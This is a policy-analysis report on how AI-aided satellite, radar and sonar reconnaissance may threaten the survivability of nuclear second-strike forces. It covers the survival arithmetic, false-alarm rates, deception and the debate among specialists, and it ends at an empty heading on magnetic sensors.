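# Nuclear Arms Control and Crisis Stability in the Age of AI-Enabled Reconnaissance

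## What are second-strike forces and crisis stability?

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if enough of those weapons would survive an attack aimed at them. Nuclear-armed states therefore try to protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Some missiles are kept in reinforced concrete shafts. Many others are carried on trucks or submarines, and survive because the opponent does not know where they are. Cheaper satellites, better radar and machine learning (software that learns from examples to recognise patterns) may be making those hidden weapons easier to find. Specialists disagree about how much easier, how governments will behave if they believe hidden weapons can be found, and whether agreements could limit the danger.

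Nine states have nuclear weapons. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2026. The United States and Russia own about 83 per cent of them. About 4,012 warheads were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on ballistic missiles at high alert.

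Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. The extreme case is a disarming strike, a first strike meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate meaningfully. A government may want counterforce weapons even if it does not expect to disarm its opponent, because they can also serve damage limitation, which means reducing the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war, partly by destroying the opponent's weapons first. Missile defence also limits damage. It and counterforce reinforce each other, since destroying weapons before launch leaves fewer to intercept, and a defence that 500 warheads would overwhelm might cope with 20.

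The opponent has no good way to tell these motives apart, because both involve the same missiles and satellites. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, therefore treat damage limitation and weaker deterrence as two results of making nuclear forces easier to destroy, since one side has a better chance of limiting damage and the other is less confident that it could retaliate.

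### Two kinds of stability

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when war looks likely. It concerns what leaders do within hours or days with the forces they already have. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels driven to build more or different weapons to stay safe, and it concerns budgets and weapons production over many years.

The same decision can improve crisis stability and worsen arms race stability, or the reverse. If a state doubles its mobile missiles because it fears they are vulnerable, a first strike against it looks less promising, which improves crisis stability, but the opponent may respond with more warheads and sensors. Conversely, a treaty that froze two small, vulnerable forces would stop the buildup but leave each side with a reason to strike first.

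The number of warheads on each missile also affects crisis stability. Russia has about 40 SS-18 missiles in silos, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). Each can carry ten warheads but is estimated to carry five now. If the missiles were fully loaded, an attacker that used two warheads on each silo could destroy as many as 400 warheads with 80. The 400 American land-based missiles carry one warhead each, so an attacker would need 800 warheads to destroy 400 in the same way. Concentrating warheads in fixed silos makes them a more tempting target and gives their owner a reason to fire early.

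### The forces of the nine states

The table lists launchers rather than warheads, except in its last column. The Russian row comes from the same *Bulletin* estimate, and the Chinese row from the journal's *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The other rows follow Kristensen and Korda, whose tables do not separate silos from mobile launchers for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Submarine entries show the number of boats, then the most missiles they could carry.

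| State | Missiles in silos | Mobile launchers | Submarines (missiles) | Bombers and other aircraft | Warheads in stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | up to 126 | 198 | 13 (208) | 60 | 4,400 |
| United States | 400 | 0 | 14 (280) | 65 | 3,700 |
| China | 343 | 132 intercontinental, 300 intermediate-range | 6 (72) | 20 | 620 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 4 (64) | 50 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 4 (64) | 0 | 225 |
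| India | not separated | 88 land-based in all | 3 (16) | 48 | 190 |
| Pakistan | not separated | 126 land-based in all | 0 | 36 | 170 |
| Israel | not separated | 50 land-based in all | 5 (20 cruise missiles, uncertain) | 50 | 90 |
| North Korea | not separated | no full count | none operational | none listed | 60 |

Only about a third of China's 300 intermediate-range launchers have a nuclear mission. China is still filling its silos, so they hold far fewer warheads than their number suggests. The figure for American aircraft excludes 30 bombers that lack nuclear equipment.

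These are outsiders' estimates, and their quality varies. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) describe cross-checking official statements, press reports and commercial satellite pictures. They have more confidence in their figures for the United States, Russia, Britain and France than in those for China, and least in those for Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea. For North Korea, South Korea's defence minister gave a range as wide as 80 to 120 warheads in August 2026, according to a Reuters report that the Carnegie Endowment circulated.

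The table also overstates what would be out of an attacker's reach on an ordinary day. Britain has four ballistic-missile submarines, but Kristensen and Korda assume that only one is at sea at a time, with about 40 warheads, and a submarine in port is a fixed target. Pakistan stores its warheads separately from its launchers, as China and India do with nearly all of theirs, so a surprise attack could target storage sites and garrisons before the launchers were armed.

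### How a force survives

The oldest way to protect a land-based missile is hardening, which means putting it in a concrete and steel silo that only a very close nuclear explosion can destroy. Building more silos adds protection because each one is another target for an attacker to hit. In *America's Strategic Deterrent*, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that supports the land-based missile force, argues that an attacker would have to commit a nearly prohibitive share of its best weapons to destroy the silos. If there were no silos, it argues, the attacker could hope to destroy bombers and submarines at their bases with relatively few weapons.

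Reconnaissance does little to change that calculation, because a silo does not move and its position is known once a satellite has photographed the construction site. The threat to a silo comes from accurate missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* describes a new American fuze that adjusts the height of the explosion to allow for the missile's aiming error, which probably improves the missile's chances of destroying a hardened silo.

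Other forces survive by moving or hiding. A mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile, does both and has little armour compared with a silo. A ballistic-missile submarine survives by staying undetected at sea. Bombers can scatter to other airfields in a crisis, and some command posts also move. Fetter and Sankaran group all of these as systems that depend on uncertainty about their location, and these are the systems that persistent surveillance can undermine. Command posts matter as much as missiles here, since a submarine will not retaliate if it never receives an order.

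A state can also keep its missiles from being destroyed on the ground by launching under attack, which means firing them on warning of an incoming strike, before it lands. In the American system, infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles, ground radar confirms the attack, and the president then decides whether to launch. Fetter and Sankaran analyze an attack from the Russian missile base at Dombarovsky on the silos around Minot, North Dakota. To get all the American missiles away in time, the president would have to give the order at least nine minutes before the first warhead arrived. That leaves about 14 minutes for a decision after radar confirmation if the warhead flies an ordinary ballistic path, and about two if it is a hypersonic glide vehicle, which flies lower and comes into radar view later. Better sensors in orbit help the defender in this case by making warning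 harder to disrupt, but leaders would still have only minutes to make a decision of enormous consequence, based on evidence that could be wrong.

### Reconnaissance as a chain

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the business of collecting and interpreting information about an opponent's forces. To destroy a hidden launcher, an attacker has to use it to complete five steps:

1. Detect: a sensor records something at a particular place, such as a long vehicle on a forest road.
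2. Identify: an analyst or a program decides that the object is a missile launcher and not a timber lorry or a decoy.
3. Track: further observations follow the vehicle as it moves, or find it again after a gap.
4. Pass to a weapon: the position reaches a missile or aircraft soon enough to be of use.
5. Check the result: the attacker establishes whether the launcher is gone or needs a second shot.

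Any delay in an attack gives a mobile launcher time to move. An intercontinental missile takes around half an hour to arrive, and a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in that time. It is also hard for the attacker to confirm that a strike destroyed the launcher. American navigation satellites carry sensors that register the location and power of a nuclear explosion, but these sensors can't detect whether the launcher was underneath it.

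Machine learning is used mainly in the second step. The usual tool is a neural network, which starts with random internal settings. Engineers show it a large collection of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the settings after each error until the network sorts the pictures correctly and, ideally, sorts new ones correctly too. Fetter and Sankaran consider this kind of classification one of the most mature uses of machine learning. For missile hunting, the network would receive images of launcher-like vehicles from across a wide area and pick out the few real launchers. Automated sorting is attractive because satellites produce far more imagery than human analysts could examine. The company Planet alone operates more than 150 small satellites that photograph the entire Earth every day.

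Software can also help track targets by linking scattered sightings into one route, assess strikes by comparing pictures from before and after, and cue sensors. The US military has tested programs that search many kinds of data for patterns that precede an attack, and has funded research into recognising preparations for a missile launch. But a classifier can only work on what a sensor has recorded, and ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together over land only about 30 per cent of the time.

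Machine learning can fail without any visible sign, even on the tasks that suit it best. Fetter and Sankaran recount a US Air Force experiment with a program trained to spot a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent success. An attacker must also account for the false alarm rate, the share of harmless objects that a detection system wrongly marks as targets, because each false target uses up a weapon or the time needed to rule it out.

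### The arithmetic of survival

A short formula connects the chain to the size of the force that remains:

Expected survivors = N × (1 − *p* × *q*)

Here *N* is the number of launchers, *p* is the chance that the attacker finds a given launcher and still knows its position when the weapon arrives, and *q* is the chance that the attacker then destroys it. With 100 launchers and both chances at 0.9, the attacker destroys 81 on average and 19 survive. With both at 0.99, about two survive.

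Destroying every launcher would matter most to an attacker, but averages do not show how likely that is. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none of the 100 survives is (*p* × *q*) to the power of 100. If *p* and *q* are both 0.9, that chance is less than one in a billion. If both are 0.99, it is about 13 per cent. Somebody might consider attacking at those odds, though at least one launcher would still survive about seven times in eight.

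High values of *p* are hard to reach because *p* is the product of the success rates for detection, identification and tracking. If each succeeds nine times in ten, the attacker has a usable location for only 73 per cent of the launchers. To bring *p* to 0.99, each has to succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time while the opponent tries to disrupt all three.

The attacker can raise *q* more simply by firing more weapons at each target. Two warheads that each have a 0.9 chance of destroying a target have a combined chance of 0.99, again assuming independence. Extra warheads don't raise *p*. If the attacker finds 90 of 100 launchers, the other ten survive however many weapons it fires at the 90. For silos, *p* is effectively 1, so only *q* matters. One such warhead on each of the 400 American silos would leave about 40 missiles, and two on each would leave about four. Using two per silo would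 take 800 warheads, roughly half of the 1,596 that Kristensen and Korda estimate Russia has on its ballistic missiles, so the Heritage Foundation's point about how many warheads an attack would use has some force.

Independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation, because a cloud bank, a new type of decoy or a blind spot in a classifier would affect many launchers at once. In an extreme case, the search has a 0.99 probability of finding every launcher and otherwise finds none. With *q* at 0.99, the average number of survivors is still about two, but the chance of destroying all 100 launchers rises from 13 per cent to 36 per cent, and the chance that all 100 survive and can fire back is now one per cent. An attacker who tested the system only in peacetime would have trouble knowing which of these situations it faced.

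At the same odds, a small force is much more likely than a large one to be destroyed completely. If all 198 of Russia's mobile launchers had left their garrisons and both chances were 0.9, about 38 would be expected to survive, most of them carrying several warheads. A country with one submarine at sea would have about a four-in-five chance of losing it. To have a 95 per cent chance of keeping that submarine, with *q* still at 0.9, the country must keep the opponent's chance of finding it below about 6 per cent.

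## Can AI-aided reconnaissance track mobile missiles on land?

Satellites can now watch missile bases cheaply and often, so an attacker has a fair chance of noticing when mobile launchers leave. Following the launchers afterwards is much harder, because they can move at night or under cloud and their crews try to hide them. No public evidence shows that any state can follow a large mobile force continuously. But the military programmes that attempt it are secret, and the commercial technology behind them is improving quickly.

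### Cameras in orbit

Detailed satellite images have become far cheaper. The French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993 weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million to build and had a resolution of 10 metres, about half the length of a large missile launcher. Fetter and Sankaran compare them with Planet's SkySats, which weigh 110 kilograms, cost less than $5 million each and have a resolution of half a metre. Launch prices have also fallen, from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. In 2024 Planet's 21 SkySats could photograph a place about six times a day, and the company planned to raise that to 30.

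Darkness and cloud still block these cameras' view most of the time, and an attacker could see a whole force at once even less often. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather records for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States. A satellite could have photographed all four at the same time in only 64 of 8,760 hours, and three of the four less than 10 per cent of the time. They conclude that even continuous optical coverage should not seriously threaten a nuclear force.

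Optical images are more useful before a crisis. Analysts can use years of them to map garrisons, shelters and the roads a heavy launcher could use, which shrinks the area other sensors have to search later. This work doesn't require a government. Loss (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle* that private analysts have found many of North Korea's missile bases and likely launch sites in commercial images.

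### Radar and radio signals

Imaging radar sends out its own radio pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. The satellite moves along its orbit as it collects the echoes, and a computer combines them as if one enormous antenna had received them all. The operator must choose between scanning a wide strip coarsely and examining a small spot in detail. That makes imaging radar better at checking a suspicious place than at searching a province.

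Moving-target radar uses the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when the reflecting object moves towards or away from the radar. The US military has used it from aircraft since 1991 to follow vehicles across a battlefield. But aircraft can't fly over Russia or China in peacetime, and in wartime air defences would threaten them. A satellite avoids both problems, but it travels at about 7.5 kilometres a second, so the ground beneath it also produces a large Doppler shift, and a lorry driving at 30 kilometres an hour changes the relative speed by only about a thousandth. The Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 still detected cars moving as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour. Once a launcher parks, moving-target radar can no longer distinguish it from the ground.

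In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined several designs for a space radar that could find and follow mobile launchers. The most capable of these is a useful comparison for the small radar satellites whose images the Finnish company ICEYE now sells.

| | Congressional Budget Office design, 2007 | ICEYE satellites, as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of satellites | 21 | 18 |
| Cost to build | $33–46 billion in all, with design | $5–10 million each |
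| Resolution | 1 metre | as fine as 0.25 metres |
| Area one satellite can search per orbit (ICEYE = 1) | about 100 | 1 |

ICEYE's pictures are sharper and far cheaper, but they cover much less ground. On these figures, ICEYE's 18 satellites together could search less than 1 per cent of the area that the 21 large ones could. Matching the large ones would take about 2,100 small satellites, at a cost of $10–21 billion, excluding launch and operation. That is less than the cost of the 2007 design, and SpaceX already had a larger constellation in orbit in April 2024, with more than 5,800 communication satellites. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. However, the comparison overstates the capability of small satellites in one respect, because a large antenna is better at detecting slow vehicles from orbit.

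Even the expensive design could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time, with an average wait of seven minutes. For fairly fast-moving vehicles, coverage would have risen to between 40 and 67 per cent on the most optimistic assumptions, with an average wait of 2.5 to 6.5 minutes. Raising imaging coverage to 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

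A group of satellites can also locate a radio transmitter by comparing the signals that each satellite receives, so they may be able to find a launcher or command post that has a distinctive transmission. This method doesn't work on a launcher whose crew transmits nothing.

The United States and China are both building large constellations of military satellites. China launched more than 400 satellites in the two years before May 2024 as part of an effort to use them for surveillance and targeting, and the US Space Development Agency has begun building networks of small satellites. Both countries want these systems mainly for conventional war, but a radar that can follow a lorry carrying an anti-ship missile may also be able to follow one carrying a nuclear missile. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken 2020) describes the American, Chinese and Russian plans for tracking moving targets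 as highly secret. Outsiders therefore don't know how long a given road goes unobserved or how slow a vehicle the radars can follow, which are the two figures that would matter most.

### What happens when a launcher drops out of sight

A vehicle that drives at speed *v* for time *t* can end up anywhere within a circle of radius *v* × *t*, so the area to search grows with the square of *t*. The table uses an assumed speed of 30 kilometres an hour.

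| Time unseen | Where such a gap could come from | Greatest distance | Area to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | a very dense constellation | 1 km | 3 sq km |
| 7 minutes | average wait for an image in the 2007 design | 3.5 km | 38 sq km |
| 10 minutes | a brief loss of coverage | 5 km | 79 sq km |
| 30 minutes | flight of an intercontinental missile | 15 km | 707 sq km |
| 48 minutes | 30 evenly spaced satellite passes a day | 24 km | 1,810 sq km |

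These are upper limits, because heavy launchers mostly keep to roads. If there is only one road, a 10-minute gap leaves 10 kilometres of it to check. Side roads, bridges, tunnels and sheds add places to hide, although an attacker with good maps will know most of them in advance.

The attacker also has to tell the launcher apart from other vehicles after each gap in coverage. If the next satellite pass shows 40 lorries in the area the launcher could have reached, it might be any of them. A gap of several minutes may not matter on an empty forest road, but one minute near a busy junction could be enough to lose the launcher.

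A mobile launcher can also move while the attacking missile is in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new target positions after launch because, according to Fetter and Sankaran, it fears an opponent could interfere with the updates or even divert the warhead. Even with updates, current ballistic warheads can't manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about ten minutes into the flight. The attacker could therefore watch a launcher drive away from the aim point without being able to redirect the weapon.

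One alternative is a barrage, using nuclear explosions to cover every place the launcher could have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes between several and a dozen warheads for a launcher that must stay on a single road, and at least several dozen if it can use many roads or leave them. Even at two dozen warheads per launcher, attacking Russia's 198 mobile launchers this way would take about 4,750 warheads, more than the entire American stockpile.

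North Korea is much easier to search. Loss describes an analysis by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who calculated that 20 imaging-radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of the country's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Even if evenly spaced, those passes would be 29 minutes apart. Lieber and Press fill the gaps with eight radar drones, four outside North Korean airspace and four inside it, which together could watch about 97 per cent of the roads persistently. Drones could not do the same for Russia or China, where launchers can operate far inland and strong air defences protect the interior. Loss also objects that the calculation assumes the attacker recognises every launcher that a sensor captures. Machine learning could help with that recognition.

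### What machine learning adds

Besides sorting images, software can choose where to point the next sensor, so that an unclear radar image leads to a closer look within minutes. The Pentagon tried automated sorting in Project Maven, which it launched in 2017 to find targets in drone video from Iraq and Syria.

A year later, the Reuters article *Deep in the Pentagon, a secret AI program* (Stewart, 2018) reported that the US military was increasing its spending on secret research into using similar methods to predict nuclear missile launches and track mobile launchers. A pilot project focused on North Korea, and the work might later extend to Iran, Russia and China. Stewart told the radio programme Texas Standard that the research had produced an early prototype, and that large advances might eventually make people confident enough to use it in a war room. The Reuters article shows that the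 United States wanted this capability, but it is little evidence of how well the technology works eight years later.

Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues that progress will come from combining many ordinary sources rather than from one extraordinary satellite. During the Cold War, satellites passed over only occasionally and reports from agents were rare. He expects drones, hacked computers, mobile phones, security cameras and informants to observe the same target repeatedly, with AI directing the search and connecting the results. He goes further in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), where he writes that AI combined with these technologies now makes it possible to track and destroy moving targets that nobody could reliably follow until quite recently.

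He illustrates this with car insurers, whose phone apps record how customers drive and can reveal whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. The example shows how much a pattern of movements can disclose. But insured drivers choose to install the app for a discount, and a missile launcher's crew can leave their phones at the base. The comparison is most convincing for careless crews and for peacetime routines, when launchers leave through the same gates and train on the same roads.

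### The false-alarm problem

Launchers are extremely rare compared with other vehicles, so even an accurate program can produce mostly false targets. A simple ratio shows why:

False targets per true target = (*f* × *V*) / (*d* × *L*)

*V* is the number of other vehicles the program examines, *f* is the share of them it wrongly marks as launchers, *L* is the number of launchers, and *d* is the share of launchers it finds. In an example from Fetter and Sankaran, *f* is only 0.01 per cent, but the program still produces about 100 false targets for each true one. If the program finds every launcher, that result requires about a million other vehicles per launcher.

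A million other vehicles for every launcher is a demanding assumption. For Russia's 198 launchers, it would mean about 198 million other vehicles, more than the country's population. The ratio is more plausible for a small missile force in a country with heavy traffic. A program that examines the same vehicles many times could also make this many errors, since each new picture is another chance for a mistake.

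The attacker can reduce the ratio of false targets to true ones by searching fewer vehicles. If maps and earlier surveillance narrow the search to heavy vehicles near known bases, there might be 10,000 other vehicles per launcher, and the same program would produce one false target for each true one. That ratio is still bad for an attacker who has to use several warheads on each target, but analysts could check a list of that size.

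A second sensor can help even more. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1 per cent of ordinary vehicles, which makes it a hundred times less selective than the first program. If its errors are independent of the first program's, it still removes 99 of every 100 false targets. But a launcher now has to pass both tests, so if each recognises 90 per cent of launchers, the two together confirm only 81 per cent.

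With three sensors, the attacker could count an object as a launcher if at least two of them mark it. If each sensor finds 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly marks 0.01 per cent of other vehicles, this rule catches about 97 per cent of the launchers. Even with a million other vehicles per launcher, it leaves only about three false targets for every 100 launchers. Bracken's optimism about many sensors has its mathematical basis in this calculation.

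All of this depends on the sensors misidentifying different objects, but they often misidentify the same ones. A fuel tanker is shaped roughly like a missile launcher and can look similar on radar and infrared, as American pilots discovered in Iraq in 1991. If half of the 100 false targets look like launchers on both sensors, adding the second sensor still leaves about 50 of them on the list. Taking more pictures with the same sensor helps even less when the error comes from the vehicle's shape. Tracking the vehicle for several hours is more useful, because a tanker will eventually deliver fuel to a filling station.

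The attacker also has to know how often its program is wrong. The US Air Force program that reported 90 per cent success when it was right 25 per cent of the time dates from 2021 or earlier, and image recognition has improved greatly since then. The overestimate is more worrying than the low accuracy, because wartime conditions could easily differ from those in the training pictures. If a commander relied on such a program to locate 100 launchers, and every weapon destroyed whatever it was aimed at, the commander would expect ten launchers to survive, but 75 would.

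### Ways to hide, and ways to see through them

*Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence paper from 2021, sums up AI's main military use in the near term as "find and fool". Machine learning is faster and better than people at finding objects in a cluttered scene, but the owner of a mobile missile can mislead it in several ways.

The most familiar countermeasure is a decoy that looks like a launcher. An attacker can look beyond its appearance and check whether it gives off heat, moves, or has guards and support vehicles with it. The defender can add those features, but each one makes the decoy more expensive. Decoys also work better if the attacker did not see where they came from. If a satellite photographs lorries unloading inflatable launchers, the attacker can tell that they are fake.

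The reverse method is to make the real launcher look like something common. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile that would fit in a vehicle that looked identical to an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same when loaded. Fetter and Sankaran consider this especially effective, since even the sharpest satellite picture could not have distinguished the missile lorries from hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. An attacker would have had to rely on spies, notice unusual security around a lorry, or follow it from its base. Russia's present intercontinental launchers are far larger than ordinary lorries, so a similar scheme would require a smaller missile and years of work.

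Crews can counter signals intelligence by staying silent, sending very short bursts, or communicating through buried cables and lasers. But a silent crew must still receive its orders, and its commanders may want to know that it is safe. The defender can also send out many false transmissions. Fetter and Sankaran expect generative AI to make these hard to tell from real ones, and they think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for each genuine one. Jammers and radar-absorbing materials offer some protection against radar, although jamming reveals that something nearby is worth protecting.

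Finally, the defender can try to fool the classifier itself. Researchers have shown that changes to a picture too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misidentify it. A change that fools one network often fools separately trained networks, so a state could practise on its own software without seeing its opponent's. Most of these experiments used digital pictures, but some used real objects such as altered road signs. Programmers can train a network to resist known tricks, but new ones tend to defeat it. In 2020, one group of researchers broke 13 recently proposed defences. According to Fetter and Sankaran, nobody has found a defence or an attack that always works.

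Accidents can have the same effect as deliberate tricks. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot missile-defence system. Engineers had to make 11 changes to its software before it could handle the debris. They had time to make them in a conventional war lasting several weeks, but an attacker launching a disarming strike would have to succeed the first time.

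China's armed forces already train to deceive AI-aided reconnaissance. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes soldiers learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an opponent's systems. Commanders also practise noticing when their own software is wrong. This training does not show that the methods would work. China cannot be sure that they would either, because it cannot test its camouflage against a secret American classifier and may not find out that the camouflage has failed until an attack begins.

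### How good does the picture have to be?

A public exchange between specialists in 2019 set out the main disagreement. Loss and Joseph Johnson, then colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, made a sceptical argument. They pointed out that there are few pictures of real launchers but many of other vehicles. A program trained on such a collection can score well by almost never reporting a launcher. If there are a million ordinary vehicles for every launcher, a program that always answers "not a launcher" is right 99.9999 per cent of the time but never finds a launcher. Engineers can add artificial pictures of launchers to correct the imbalance, but the program may then mistake ordinary vehicles for launchers.

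Loss adds that a picture shows what a vehicle looks like, but an attacker needs to know what it is for. An opponent might also corrupt the training data. The only way to test the system fully would be to use it against another country's nuclear forces, which risks starting a nuclear war. He concludes that AI can improve the search but cannot make leaders certain that a strike would destroy every weapon.

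The shortage of pictures matters less today than in 2019, because newer image models learn general features from very large collections and then need fewer examples of a rare object. Testing has not become easier. A state can track a rival's launchers during exercises and compare the results with other intelligence, but it cannot make the rival behave as it would in a war.

Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that Loss and Johnson had judged AI as if it would work alone. Analysts can check what the software finds, and human sources and knowledge of an opponent's habits can narrow the search. Swarms of cheap drones can carry different sensors over a wide area, which reduces false alarms. An attacker could also wait for a brief period when it happened to know where all the important weapons were, so it wouldn't need perfect information every day. Kallenborn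 argues that the mere possibility of such a "window of opportunity" is destabilising.

This reply is partly persuasive, because human checking and additional sensors do reduce false alarms, as the arithmetic above shows. But checking takes time, as Kallenborn acknowledges, and a launcher can travel 5 kilometres while analysts spend ten minutes on a picture. Waiting for the right moment is also difficult, because an attacker would have to know that the window was open, and a program that overstates its accuracy could show an open window when there was none. A government that feared an imminent attack could not wait at all. Kallenborn himself expects AI's overall effect to be "significant, but not apocalyptic", and thinks it is unlikely to threaten nuclear forces from day to day.

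The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Loss and Johnson showed that AI can't guarantee a disarming strike, and Kallenborn showed that a search can be dangerous even without that guarantee. Which point matters more depends on the attacker's aim. A leader who would attack only if no missile could be fired back has to find every launcher, but one who believes war is unavoidable and wants to limit the damage may value finding half of them.

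Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, disputes an assumption both sides share, that AI mainly helps whoever is searching for the missiles. He and Marjory Blumenthal argued in War on the Rocks in 2019 that deception might turn out to be the most important military use of AI. His 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* develops the idea of "fog-of-war machines", which Karadeniz (2025), in a review of the book, describes as systems that combine AI-generated fakes, false signals and radar deception to mislead an opponent. Geist holds that total awareness of a battlefield is impossible because every observer has to reason from incomplete and possibly false evidence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes that, if he is right, AI could help nuclear deterrence survive.

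*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) treats hiding against finding as one of the four, and recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception. RAND published this broader analysis in January 2026. Geist is one of its seven authors, so it is not independent support for his view. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises how an AI deception system might work. Software would direct large numbers of physical and electronic decoys, generate false radio traffic and move real forces when no satellite was overhead. It could also reveal some real forces on purpose, if that would add to the opponent's confusion.

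The RAND paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect hiders to do well. Combining reports from many sensors into one consistent picture is what computer scientists call an NP-hard problem. No known method guarantees a quick, exact answer to such problems in every case, and the work can grow explosively as objects and reports multiply. Decoys can therefore add work out of proportion to their number, because each new sighting could belong to any of them. But NP-hardness concerns worst cases and exact solutions, while practical tracking systems use approximations that are often good enough. The paper's other reason is stronger, which is that no computer can analyse information its sensors never collected.

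American officials, whose forces would be doing the searching, have begun to worry about deception. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports their view that the information environment is already less transparent than before and that AI will make it worse. They were discussing military operations in general, but missile forces may be better placed than most to benefit from deception, because a launcher can stay under cover until it is ordered to fire, whereas a tank brigade has to come out to fight. A launcher's crew still has to practise hiding, and an opponent's satellites may be watching. Fetter and Sankaran expect that states may keep some of their countermeasures out of peacetime exercises. An attacker would then first encounter them during the attack, but the crews would have had little chance to learn whether they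 worked.

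## Can ballistic-missile submarines be found?

A submarine is easy to find in port and often possible to find in a strait or when it moves fast, but a quiet, slow-moving one in the open ocean is still extremely hard to find. Seawater blocks nearly all radio waves and absorbs light within a few hundred metres, so the satellites that threaten mobile launchers can detect almost no trace of a submarine at depth. Sound travels much farther, so most submarine hunting relies on listening. New sensors and machine learning help mainly when the search area is already small.

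### Listening from ships and the seabed

Passive sonar is a set of underwater microphones that picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It emits no sound, so the submarine cannot tell that anyone is listening. During the Cold War the United States laid long lines of these microphones on the seabed and connected them by cable to stations on shore, in a network called SOSUS. A long line is good at picking out sound from one direction against the noise of the rest of the sea.

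The distance at which a sensor can hear a submarine depends heavily on the submarine's speed. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports calculations that Jingyi Wang and colleagues made in 2021 for the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre passage between the East China Sea and the Pacific. They combined the characteristics of two American sensors with a model of how sound travels in the strait. Broadband detection uses the submarine's overall noise, and narrowband detection uses the steady tones of particular machines.

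| Sensor | Method | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Array towed by a ship | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
| SOSUS seabed array | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| SOSUS seabed array | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

The ranges are wide because the sea varies so much. Background noise in the deep part of the South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Off Hainan Island, a small change in direction can change how much sound is lost by 20 to 30 decibels, a factor of 100 to 1,000 in power. *Climate change and military power* (2024) finds that warming water also changes how sound travels, and that detection ranges are shrinking in most of the areas it covers.

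Submarines have also become much quieter. In 2009 two missile submarines, the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. Making detection software more sensitive does not solve the problem of finding quiet submarines, because it raises the false alarm rate, as it does on land.

### Active sonar and trailing

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes no noise. But the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sonar can detect the echo, so it has time to turn away. Coatings on the hull also absorb part of the pulse. In the Yellow Sea, one type of active sonar has a range of only about 3.5 to 5 kilometres, depending on the season and the depth of the sonar.

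Navies can improve sonar by placing one loud source among many silent receivers, so that a submarine can locate the source but not the receivers. Stefanick, who has researched undersea warfare since 1985, expects such fields to be among the most cost-effective sensors of the next 20 years. But they are easiest to install and maintain near home waters, where they help a state find foreign submarines that are hunting its own.

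A navy can avoid having to search for a submarine by waiting outside its port and following it as it leaves. American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, followed Soviet submarines this way. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Navy knew where every Soviet missile submarine was and had an attack submarine behind each one at sea.

That success depended on American boats being quieter than their targets and able to move faster without being heard. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre around its target to locate it. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. The US fleet also has fewer attack submarines, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985. A missile submarine can also pass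 over its own side's sensors to expose a follower, a practice Cold War analysts called delousing.

An adversary could attach a beacon to a submarine in port instead of following it at sea, but the submarine's owner could probably find any beacon strong enough for the adversary to pick up.

### Magnetic sensors

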